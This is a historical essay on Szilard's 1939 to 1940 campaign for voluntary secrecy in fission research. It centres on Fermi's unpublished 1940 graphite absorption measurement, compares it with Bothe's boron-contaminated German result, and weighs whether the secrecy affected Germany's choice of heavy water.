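# Fermi and Szilard's unpublished graphite measurement as a precedent for voluntary research secrecy

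## The campaign to withhold fission research, 1939 to 1940

In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, physicists at Columbia University in New York, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. They found that it absorbs very few, which made it a promising material for building a nuclear reactor around ordinary uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been urging secrecy on his colleagues for five years, did not want the result published. Fermi thought the idea was absurd, but he held the result back when George Pegram, the head of the physics department, asked him to. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in Germany, and the German uranium project chose heavy water instead of graphite. No law required Fermi to withhold his result, so this was voluntary secrecy, and it came at the end of a campaign that had already failed once.

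### Fission, moderators and plutonium

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may split into two lighter nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, discovered this process, called fission, around the end of 1938. Each fission releases energy and about 2.5 new neutrons on average. If one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor can therefore lose only about 1.5 neutrons per fission if the reaction is to continue, and it can easily lose that many.

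Natural uranium makes a poor fuel because more than 99% of it is the isotope uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily, especially when the neutron is slow. But fission releases fast neutrons, and as they slow down they pass through a range of energies at which uranium-238 is very likely to absorb them. A moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, can reduce this loss. If lumps of uranium are spaced out inside it, a neutron can leave one lump, slow down in the moderator and reach the next lump slow enough to split uranium-235.

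Light nuclei make the best moderators, because a neutron loses more energy when it hits a nucleus close to its own mass. Ordinary water contains hydrogen, the lightest nucleus, but hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, works extremely well but was very scarce in 1940. Graphite is nearly pure carbon, and industry made it by the ton. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum for a government committee, Szilard (1939) imagined a pile of graphite perhaps four metres on each side, weighing about 100 tonnes, with 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide embedded inside. He added that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether it would work.

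The uncertainty was largely about how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will interact with a passing neutron as an area, called a cross section, as if the nucleus were a target of that size. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The scattering cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to deflect a neutron, and the absorption cross section (some sources write "capture") measures how likely it is to absorb one. Dividing the scattering cross section by the absorption cross section gives roughly the number of times a slow neutron bounces before it is absorbed. If carbon's absorption cross section were a thousandth of its scattering cross section, a neutron would bounce about a thousand times before carbon absorbed it. Neutrons in a graphite pile bounce many times between lumps of uranium, so even a tiny chance of absorption in each collision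 can stop the chain reaction.

A reactor can make the material for a bomb. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays first into neptunium and then into plutonium. Plutonium undergoes fission much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium, which is far easier than separating two isotopes of the same element. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used plutonium. In 1939 nobody had yet seen this route. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the main history of the campaign, points out that physicists then pictured an atomic bomb as a mass of many tons of natural uranium. They rightly thought such a bomb was unlikely to be built for years, if ever, which helps explain their doubts about secrecy.

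### The attempt of 1939

Szilard had begun thinking about a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with others working on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two more countries. The leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they were not used to secrecy in science.

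By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up as well. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. After hearing about fission, he cabled on 26 January 1939 to ask the Admiralty to disregard the letter. Both documents survive in the file that accompanies his taped recollections, published after his death as "Reminiscences", in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969). Those recollections are also the source for most of the remarks about secrecy attributed to Fermi, so Fermi's side of the argument is known largely through Szilard, who disagreed with him.

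In Szilard's telling, he first sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that the subject ought to be secret, and Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Pressed for a reason, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if one may die of it. Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a possibility that would probably come to nothing, while he himself took it to mean acting as though the possibility were real.

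On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris. He said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable that might follow some weeks later. He warned that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to bombs, which would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, had reached no conclusion, and would give Joliot's opinion serious weight. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy. As Weart observes, the French had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they held back. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

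The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium for a neutron source, and he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on the afternoon of 3 March. Fermi and Anderson confirmed the result with a different experiment. Szilard and Zinn (1939) dated their paper 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Both Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, and asked it to delay printing them.

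A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington. Szilard and Teller favoured secrecy. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would go along with the majority. He promised to have the papers held indefinitely. Before leaving Washington, the three learned of the French note in *Nature*, and Fermi concluded that there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard disagreed. The French had not yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission, and he expected Joliot to agree to secrecy once he realised that the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to Pegram, who took several weeks to make it.

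On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, cabled Halban a full proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Eugene Wigner, another friend of Szilard's, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In the United States a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, joined the arrangement.

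Niels Bohr, then visiting from Copenhagen, also went along with the plan and drafted a letter asking his own institute to wait before publishing. But he very much doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it difficult if not impossible to keep truly important results from military experts when the subject was already public.

Only the French had yet to agree. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, since Science Service, an American news agency, had already told the press about work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. This involved a misunderstanding, because Roberts had seen the few neutrons that fission fragments emit some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but a later Science Service release had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of his. Szilard cabled back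 that Roberts's paper was harmless, that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, and that the Americans were still waiting. Joliot replied that he had studied the question, and "my opinion is to publish now".

Accounts of Joliot's reasons differ. Henry Smyth, who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), blamed a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. The French physicists gave more reasons in later recollections, which Weart collects. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team needed to be first if it was to raise money for industrial nuclear power. The physicists also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that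 manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of German or Soviet hands. The evidence closest to the event is Joliot's letter to Szilard of 19 April. In it he said that he understood the reasons for delay and agreed with an accord in principle, but that it could work only if it included every laboratory likely to study the question. Others were already at work, and articles in the scientific and popular press had described the energy that fission might yield. He wrote that these were his only reasons. He had some cause to leave out priority and funding, so the later recollections may well be the fuller account.

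Pegram then decided to publish, according to Szilard partly because Rabi mistakenly believed that the Columbia results had leaked. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew them, but Szilard said he had told Goldhaber himself, under a promise of secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated between three and four neutrons per fission, while the Columbia group had estimated about two. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper convinced many physicists. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

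In July, Szilard wrote to Joliot that, as far as he could see, the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and it might still be possible to stop certain publications later.

### The papers held back in 1940

By the end of 1939 the war had brought about much of the secrecy that the cables had failed to secure, and physicists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, went on publishing almost as before. President Roosevelt had appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after Szilard and Albert Einstein warned him about uranium, and Szilard hoped that it would also deal with secrecy. He suggested to Briggs that young physicists who gave up publication should be paid extra, since they had not yet made a reputation and were giving up the means of doing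 so. The committee did almost nothing. When it met on 27 April 1940, the most that Szilard could get was a remark from Admiral Harold Bowen, who was observing, that the scientists might organise their own censorship.

By then Szilard had a paper of his own waiting at the *Physical Review*. It gave detailed calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. Weart treats withholding the paper as the one step wholly within Szilard's power, but Szilard's correspondence with Tate suggests that it was also partly a bargaining move. When he submitted the full version on 14 February, he told Tate that the government might ask for a delay but that he did not think this very likely. He later recalled that he meant to publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action on uranium. Einstein raised the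 question of withholding the paper in a letter that Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, passed to Roosevelt in March. Tate accepted the paper in early April and asked for cuts. On 23 May Szilard wrote that Briggs had requested a delay, and that more papers of this kind would probably follow and raise "questions of principle".

Next, in late April, Szilard persuaded Anderson to withdraw his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof.

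The $6,000 that the Uranium Committee had promised the previous October finally reached Columbia, which spent about half of it on graphite and cadmium. Fermi and Anderson then measured how strongly the graphite absorbed neutrons. Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that perhaps they should not publish the value. Fermi, he recalled, "really lost his temper", and Szilard saw nothing more to say. The next time he dropped in, Fermi told him that Pegram had come by and thought they should not publish it. Pegram had decided in favor of publication in April 1939 but decided against it a year later. Fermi had not changed his mind, but he again deferred.

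Weart and Szilard both date the decision to withhold the carbon measurement to the spring of 1940, and the surviving dates support them, although some retellings put it in the autumn. Smyth records that the Uranium Committee heard at its late April meeting that the measurements were under way at Columbia and should soon give a result. On 15 May Sachs reported to Roosevelt's aide, General Edwin Watson, that carbon absorbed appreciably less than people had thought, so Fermi had his value by the middle of May. Only Szilard's memory dates Pegram's request, but he remembered it as following directly on the measurement, which makes May the most likely month. An autumn date on Anderson and Fermi's written report would not change this, because it would show only when they wrote up the work.

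At the end of May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper that worried him more than any of these. Turner had worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, which he predicted would undergo fission. He had described how to make plutonium without realising that this was also the easiest way to make a bomb. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, and his wording implied an official effort to withhold papers, though that effort barely existed yet. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

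### Breit's committee

The *Physical Review* of 15 June nevertheless carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had made neptunium, the first step of Turner's route, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had been studying elements heavier than uranium and did not connect their work with reactors or weapons. The arrangement failed here because it relied on authors to recognise a dangerous result, and McMillan and Abelson had not recognised theirs as one. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

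Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was already working on a more systematic way to control publication. After long talks with Szilard and Wigner, he proposed a committee for this purpose at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the meeting to April, while Weart places Breit's opportunity around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee covering all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of its uranium subcommittee. Without waiting for further authority, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him doubtful papers before printing them. He mailed these to his subcommittee, told the editors its decisions, and allowed the sensitive papers to go to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks, fission research had almost disappeared from American journals. The arrangement was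 still nominally in force in June 1945, though by then most physicists were doing war work and submitted very few papers for review.

Weart says that physicists carried out the procedure entirely by themselves, with no government participation. That is fair in the legal sense, since no editor or author was under orders, but it slightly understates the government's involvement. Smyth lists Briggs, who ran a federal bureau and chaired the president's Uranium Committee, as a member of the uranium subcommittee.

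The plan had changed little since Weisskopf's cable. As in 1939, authors were to send papers to journals to secure their priority, Tate was to help at the *Physical Review*, and cooperating laboratories were to see the manuscripts. The situation had changed more. Germany was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit also had fewer people to persuade. The 1939 plan needed laboratories in four countries to agree, and one refusal was enough to end it, whereas Breit needed only the Americans because the war had already silenced the rest.

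Who asked also mattered. The French had heard from Szilard and Weisskopf, and Weart thinks they might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard could not persuade Fermi in 1939 or 1940, but Pegram could in 1940. Breit, newly elected to the National Academy, wrote to editors as a member of an institution they knew. Working through editors also let him catch a paper even when its author had no idea it was sensitive.

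Breit also told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Physicists, including Szilard, cared about this. Soon after submitting his reactor paper, Szilard had corrected an error on one page, photographed the corrected page and mailed it to himself to get a postmark, dated 21 February 1940. In May 1946, still trying to get the paper published, he sent that page to Tate as proof of the date and asked for it back.

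## The graphite measurements in America and Germany, 1940 to 1942

The value that Fermi held back, for the absorption cross section of carbon, was 3.0 millibarns (mb). About nine months later, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg obtained 7.5 mb. A modern simulation gives 3.15 mb, much closer to Fermi's value. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the figures from the original reports and came to a kinder view of Bothe. In their account, Fermi's number was nearly right for pure carbon mostly by accident, and his graphite absorbed a good deal more than he thought. Bothe's graphite was worse than any that the Americans considered.

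### The diffusion method

Carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a small sample shows almost nothing. Both groups therefore measured how far neutrons spread through a large block of graphite. The less the graphite absorbs, the farther the neutrons get. Detectors at different distances show how the number of neutrons changes through the block, and from this physicists work out the diffusion length, L. The absorption cross section then follows:

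absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre. Because the length L is squared, a 5% error in it causes an error of about 10% in the absorption. The scattering cross section has to come from another experiment, and if that value is too low, the calculated absorption is too high.

Both the Americans and the Germans used too low a scattering cross section for carbon. Physicists at Columbia had measured 4.1 barns in 1935, and a Cambridge group had since measured 4.8. Fermi used the Columbia value, and so did Bothe and the theorist Werner Heisenberg, who rounded it to 4. The modern figure is 4.93 barns, so this error alone made the wartime absorption values on both sides roughly 20% too high.

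The method also does not show which atoms absorbed the neutrons. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as a carbon atom, so absorption by a few parts per million of boron in the graphite can be mistaken for absorption by the carbon.

### Fermi and Anderson's value

Fermi and Anderson made their measurement in April 1940, using a graphite column that contained no uranium. They put a neutron source inside and placed detectors at various points. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of some 90 wartime reactor experiments, gives the column's weight as about 3,300 kg, which fits Smyth's description of a column measuring 3 by 3 by 8 feet. Fermi and Anderson's written report is dated 25 September.

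To count only the slow neutrons, they took readings with and without a cadmium screen. Cadmium absorbs slow neutrons strongly, so the difference between the readings should give the number of slow ones. Fermi had devised this technique in 1935, assuming that cadmium stops only neutrons with energies below about 1 electronvolt, but it also stops some faster ones. The neutrons he counted as slow were therefore faster on average than he believed. Because nuclei absorb faster neutrons less readily, he underestimated the absorption.

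Park and colleagues think the cadmium error very probably explains the low result, because ordinary commercial graphite should not have given 3.0 mb. The column probably consisted of a grade from the United States Graphite Company, for which the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme) reported 6.4 mb in 1942, or 5.2 mb with the modern scattering value. Fermi and Anderson had considered only water vapour and air as possible impurities, so they took their figure to be that of carbon itself. However, Bothe used cadmium in much the same way in 1941, and his result was not too low, so the error may well explain part of the low result but does not obviously explain all of it. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago repeated the measurement in 1942 and obtained 4.9 mb, which the Manhattan Project then used as its value for carbon.

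The result did not settle the matter for the Americans in 1940 either. Pegram told Briggs that August that the spring experiments had left the chain reaction "not definitely proven", though "still further from being definitely disproven". Halban and his French colleagues had built a similar graphite column in Grenoble in late 1939, and according to Reed, the absorption they found was apparently too high for graphite to look suitable.

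### German estimates and the boron problem

Heisenberg started from the same figure as Fermi, but he had calculated it. In December 1939 he reported to the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the German uranium project, that carbon should absorb about 3 mb, and he warned that such estimates could be wrong by 50% or more. By February 1940 he doubted that even pure carbon would be good enough, although he thought that arranging the uranium in plates might help. In April Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor arranged this way would multiply neutrons only about a tenth as well as one with heavy water if carbon absorbed 3 mb, and not at all if it absorbed 7.8 mb.

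German physicists also knew that boron could ruin graphite as a moderator. Georg Joos, who had alerted the Ministry of Education to fission in 1939, wrote in March 1940 that one boron atom per million carbon atoms was just about tolerable. He and Wilhelm Hanle tested charcoal, imported graphite and arc-lamp carbon at Göttingen and found too much boron in all of them. They tried to remove the boron by passing a 300-ampere current through the rods, but this usually shattered them and left the boron in place. Only carbon made from sugar or starch was pure enough, and Joos proposed having a chemical firm make a few kilograms of it.

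The German researchers had not yet tested electrographite, the purest graphite that German industry made in bulk. Bothe first experimented with graphite in June 1940, using a cube 70 cm on each side. The material was uneven and fairly dirty, but Hermann Schüler, who analysed its spectrum, found no boron. Bothe thought pure carbon might absorb even fewer neutrons than Heisenberg had estimated, and he recommended building a test reactor from carbon and uranium oxide straight away, half a year before he reported against graphite.

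### Bothe and Jensen's experiment

For the second attempt, Bothe and Jensen obtained much better material, electrographite from Siemens Plania that left only 0.09% ash when burned. They built a sphere 110 cm across from tightly fitting blocks and lowered it in a rubber cover into a tank of water. A radon-beryllium source at the centre gave off neutrons, many of which escaped into the water, slowed down there and drifted back into the graphite. Bothe and Jensen left detectors coated with dysprosium oxide in the sphere overnight, one 6 cm from the centre and another 50 cm from it, and measured their radioactivity the next day.

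They did this with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere. The cadmium blocked the slow neutrons returning from the water, so the difference between the two runs showed how the number of those neutrons fell toward the center. On average the difference was 1.36 times as large at the outer detector as at the inner one, which gave a diffusion length of 36 ± 2 cm. If carbon's absorption cross section had been only 3 mb, the length would have been 61 cm.

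The graphite had a density of 1.68 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes N about 8.4 × 10²² atoms. With L = 36 cm and a scattering cross section of 4 barns, the formula gives

1 / (3 × (8.4 × 10²²)² × 4 × 10⁻²⁴ × 36²) ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²

or about 9.1 mb. Park and colleagues give 9.2 mb, and the small difference comes from rounding.

Bothe and Jensen then asked how much of this was due to impurities. They burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a disc and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. If impurities in the ash explained the whole gap between Heisenberg's estimate and their own measurement, the disc should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only about 7%. They therefore attributed 1.7 mb to the ash and the remaining 7.5 ± 1 mb to carbon itself. In their report of January 1941, they concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities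 could "hardly be considered" as a moderator without enriched uranium.

That value could not by itself rule out pure carbon, because it was so close to Höcker's limit of 7.8 mb. But a reactor would have contained the actual graphite, impurities included, and its value of 9.2 mb was clearly over the limit.

With the modern scattering value of 4.93 barns and L still at 36 cm, the same calculation gives a lower result of about 7.4 mb. Park and colleagues also recalculated the length, which Bothe had rounded. His ratio of 1.36 corresponds to 35.43 cm, which brings their corrected value to about 7.7 mb. The difference between the two lengths matters little, since Bothe's own uncertainty of 2 cm changes the result by nearly 1 mb in either direction. The corrected value is 0.1 mb below Höcker's limit, but Höcker's calculation also rested on uncertain data, so that margin is too small to be meaningful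 and the graphite was at best barely usable.

### The missing boron

Most of what remained was boron. In April 1941 Hanle reported that Bothe's electrographite contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms. He calculated that 9 per million would explain the whole difference between Bothe's value for carbon and Heisenberg's. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to between 6 and 8, about the limit of what his method could detect, by comparing the graphite with boron-free carbon made from sugar. He had trouble finding boron-free carbon because some of the sugar he bought also contained boron.

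Seven parts per million of boron add about 4.3 mb to carbon's 3.15 mb, and a trace of cadmium that Hanle found brings the total to 7.7 mb, within 1% of the corrected Bothe value. Neither measurement is precise enough to justify so close a match, but two independent methods indicate the same amount of boron.

Bothe had missed the boron because much of it escaped when he burned the graphite to ash. He knew that the manufacturer had heated the graphite to about 2,400°C, far hotter than his own furnace, so he reasoned that any impurity that had survived the first heating would not boil away during the second. That would have been sound if the boron had stayed in the form of boron carbide, a very stable compound. But some of the carbide breaks down while the graphite is forming, and single boron atoms lodge in the carbon crystal. When the carbon around them burns, they also combine with oxygen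 and leave as boron oxides. Researchers did not fully understand this process until the 1950s.

Hanle came close to the answer in April 1941, when he suggested that boron might escape during burning as boron monoxide, a compound chemists had first reported the previous October. According to Park and colleagues, Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. Army Ordnance circulated the project's reports on a need-to-know basis. When Bothe and Jensen published their experiment in 1944, they mentioned that tiny amounts of boron might have escaped. They also used a scattering value of 4.5 barns, which lowered their result for carbon to 6.4 mb.

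Park and colleagues call the old scattering value Bothe's most important avoidable mistake, though boron had a larger effect. Correcting the scattering takes 1.5 mb off the total, and boron accounts for more than half of what is left. Reed, in *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020), also judges that Bothe and Jensen designed and carried out the experiment well, but that impurities they did not appreciate spoiled the result.

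Heisenberg gave another explanation in a 1967 interview, saying that nitrogen in the air between Bothe's blocks had absorbed neutrons. This is unlikely, because Bothe described the blocks as tightly packed and boron already accounts for the extra absorption. Park and colleagues add that 1% of air would have raised the result from 7.7 to 17.7 mb, but that can be right only if 1% of the atoms belonged to air. Air is over a thousand times less dense than graphite, so gaps taking up 1% of the volume would have added only about 0.01 mb, which makes Heisenberg's explanation even less likely than they suggest.

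Fermi found a similar shortfall about two weeks before Bothe and Jensen reported theirs. In December 1940 Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had examined graphite from the Speer Carbon Company for Szilard and found 0.78 parts per million of boron by weight. Fermi checked this in the first days of January 1941 by measuring the ash. MacPherson's figure implied 1.22 mb of absorption, but Fermi found only 0.53 mb.

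Szilard guessed the reason and wrote to MacPherson on 17 January that boron oxide might escape with the carbon dioxide as the graphite burned, leaving perhaps only a third of the boron in the ash. MacPherson, reasoning much as Bothe had, expected on theoretical grounds that the loss would be small and did not think it worth studying further. Szilard kept asking the manufacturers how to find and remove boron. National Carbon eventually replied that making boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. In a request for funds that February, Szilard wrote that much purer graphite might turn out to be important.

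### The German Army's review

Army Ordnance reviewed the whole uranium project in a report dated 28 February 1942. The report gave Bothe and Jensen's value of 7.5 mb and stated that a carbon reactor was impossible at that level. It added that a later examination had found a small amount of boron in the graphite, so carbon probably absorbed less than they had measured. Army Ordnance still rejected carbon because it considered making a purer form "practically impossible". It thought carbon might become useful if Germany learned to separate uranium isotopes on a large scale, but until then heavy water was its main choice. The Norwegian plant that supplied the heavy water had expanded to a ton a year, and a further expansion to 4 or 5 tons was in preparation.

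The Army therefore knew about the boron when it rejected graphite. The weaker part of its reasoning was the claim that nobody could make purer graphite. Siemens Plania had used American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material for graphite, until imports stopped in January 1940, and during the war it turned increasingly to coke made from coal. In 1947 Erich Höhne, a former director of the company, wrote to Heisenberg that it could have supplied purer graphite for scientific work at any time. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would not have solved the problem because they remove most minerals but leave the boron behind.

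### Purer graphite and the first reactor

The Americans also did not know by the end of 1941 whether a graphite pile could sustain a chain reaction. They measured progress by the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a very large pile. A chain reaction needs k to be above 1. In the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported a value of about 0.87 for a pile of graphite and uranium oxide. Smyth recalled general agreement that purer materials would raise k, but nobody was certain that it would pass 1.

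That winter Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison, physicists on the project, visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania. Speer had found that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery contained unusually few impurities. Hilberry and Allison persuaded the company to leave out other coke and pitch that it normally added, although this halved the yield. In May 1942 a pile with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995.

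Speer was too small to supply a full reactor, so the project turned to National Carbon, with a wartime priority high enough to push aside the company's other orders. National Carbon raised its furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and doubled the heating time, which drove off more of the metals. It machined the graphite dry and even washed the workers' clothes in soap without boron. It called the product AGOT. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime values for each grade with the modern scattering cross section:

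| Graphite | Ash (%) | Wartime value (mb) | Corrected value (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 0.092 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, standard grade | 0.075 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| United States Graphite | 0.053 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer, Kendall coke | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon AGOT, Kendall coke | 0.030 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | none | none | 3.2 |

Even the standard American grade absorbed far fewer neutrons than the Siemens material. Park and colleagues credit the Kendall coke with most of the further improvement and the hotter furnaces with the rest. *The Structure and Properties of Artificial and Natural Graphite* (Neubert, Royal and Van Dyken, 1956) suggests that the coke mattered less. Most of the boron in finished graphite seemed to come from the coal-tar pitch used as a binder, and in trial runs Kendall coke gave 0.48 parts per million of boron,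 compared with 0.66 for an ordinary coke. National Carbon soaked its standard grade in pitch a second time and Speer did not, so part of Speer's advantage may have come from using less pitch.

The purity of the uranium also mattered. In July 1942 a pile achieved a k above 1 for the first time, at 1.007, and Smyth links this result to a new supply of purified uranium oxide.

Fermi's group began building the reactor at the University of Chicago on 16 November 1942. It contained 385.5 tons of graphite in about 40,000 bricks, with some 40 tons of uranium oxide and just over 6 tons of uranium metal, which the builders put at the centre. The chain reaction became self-sustaining at 3:36 p.m. on 2 December. Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, when he estimated its power at half a watt.

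## Whether the unpublished result changed the German project

Documents show that Fermi withheld his value in 1940 and that the German Army rejected graphite in 1942. They cannot show that the secrecy caused the rejection, because German physicists never saw the value and so left no record of a reaction to it. Any claim that the secrecy mattered is therefore an inference about what they would have done with the value. That inference depends on why Germany gave up graphite, and the usual explanation has changed a good deal since the war.

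### How the explanation changed

Heisenberg's public explanation in *Nature* in 1947 was vague. In the passage that Park and colleagues quote, he attributed the rejection of graphite to either "insufficient consideration of impurities" or "deficiencies in the theory". He was no harder on Bothe in private that September, when Höhne, the former Siemens Plania director, expressed surprise that nobody had asked the company for purer graphite. Heisenberg replied that Germany could probably have made it if the authorities had taken enough interest. By 1967 he was blaming Bothe, telling an interviewer that Bothe's values were too high but "we assumed they were correct". That does not fit the Army's review of February 1942, which had already noted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured.

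In his 1976 history, Weart also treated Bothe's measurement as the reason Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. He therefore thought that if Columbia had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Richard Rhodes was less cautious in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the best-known popular history. He wrote that the secrecy came just in time to keep German researchers away from a cheap and effective moderator. Rhodes also dated Szilard's appeal to Fermi to the autumn of 1940, which makes the timing look closer than it was, and gave Bothe's result as 6.4 mb, the figure Bothe published in 1944 after changing the scattering value.

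In a 2016 interview, Rhodes said only that the measurement "may have diverted" the German programme. He added that the Germans had evidently not understood the need for pure graphite. Joos and Hanle, however, had understood it by March 1940. The simpler story is still common. In its biography of Bothe, the Nuclear Museum says the Germans fell back on heavy water, which it describes as a scarce and much less efficient substitute. Elsewhere, the museum correctly describes heavy water as a much better moderator than graphite.

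Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, had warned against accepting Heisenberg's claims uncritically. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes on his blog Restricted Data that some of the German physicists, chiefly Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, claimed after the war that they had not built a bomb because they had not wanted to, but that very few historians believe they were actively trying to avoid it. Blaming Bothe was also convenient for Heisenberg, who had supplied the scattering value that made Bothe's result too high. This does not prove Heisenberg wrong, but it is a good reason to prefer wartime documents to his memory.

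Park and colleagues went back to those documents and concluded that Germany had made a rational choice, because its best graphite contained too much boron, it lacked the coke to make better, and the Army had more urgent uses for its resources. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary of their paper by EPJ H, the journal that published it, goes further and claims that equally pessimistic tests in January 1941 dissuaded both Bothe and Fermi from using graphite. They did not dissuade Fermi, who was testing piles of graphite and uranium oxide that same year. The Army's choice was rational if nobody in Germany could make purer graphite, but Höhne's letter suggests that the Army never asked the main manufacturer.

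In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a 2014 conversation with Katja Grace about early attempts to prepare for nuclear weapons, Wellerstein made the broader complaint that popular histories tend to put individual scientists at the centre and smooth away their errors. He still considered the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, though for reasons unrelated to graphite. He credited it with getting physicists to think concretely about security and leading to institutions of secrecy that lasted for decades.

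### What Fermi's value would have told the Germans

German physicists would very probably have seen the measured value if it had been published. Officials in Germany held a secret meeting on fission within about a week of the French paper of April 1939. The *Physical Review* still reached the country during the war, since Bothe and Jensen's 1944 article cites a paper from its 1941 volume. A letter sent to the journal in May 1940 could have appeared that summer, about half a year before Bothe and Jensen measured the Siemens graphite.

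One reason to doubt that withholding the result mattered is that physicists sometimes overlooked important results even in prominent journals, as Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Soviet scientists, for example, did not use the American paper on neptunium until three years after it came out. But the Germans were looking for exactly the number that Fermi had, so they would have been much less likely to miss it.

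It is less clear that the number would have impressed the German physicists in 1940. Heisenberg had already assumed 3 mb, and both he and Höcker had found carbon's prospects poor at that value. Fermi's paper would have confirmed the assumption behind their calculations. Bothe was already recommending a test reactor made with carbon, so he needed no encouragement that summer.

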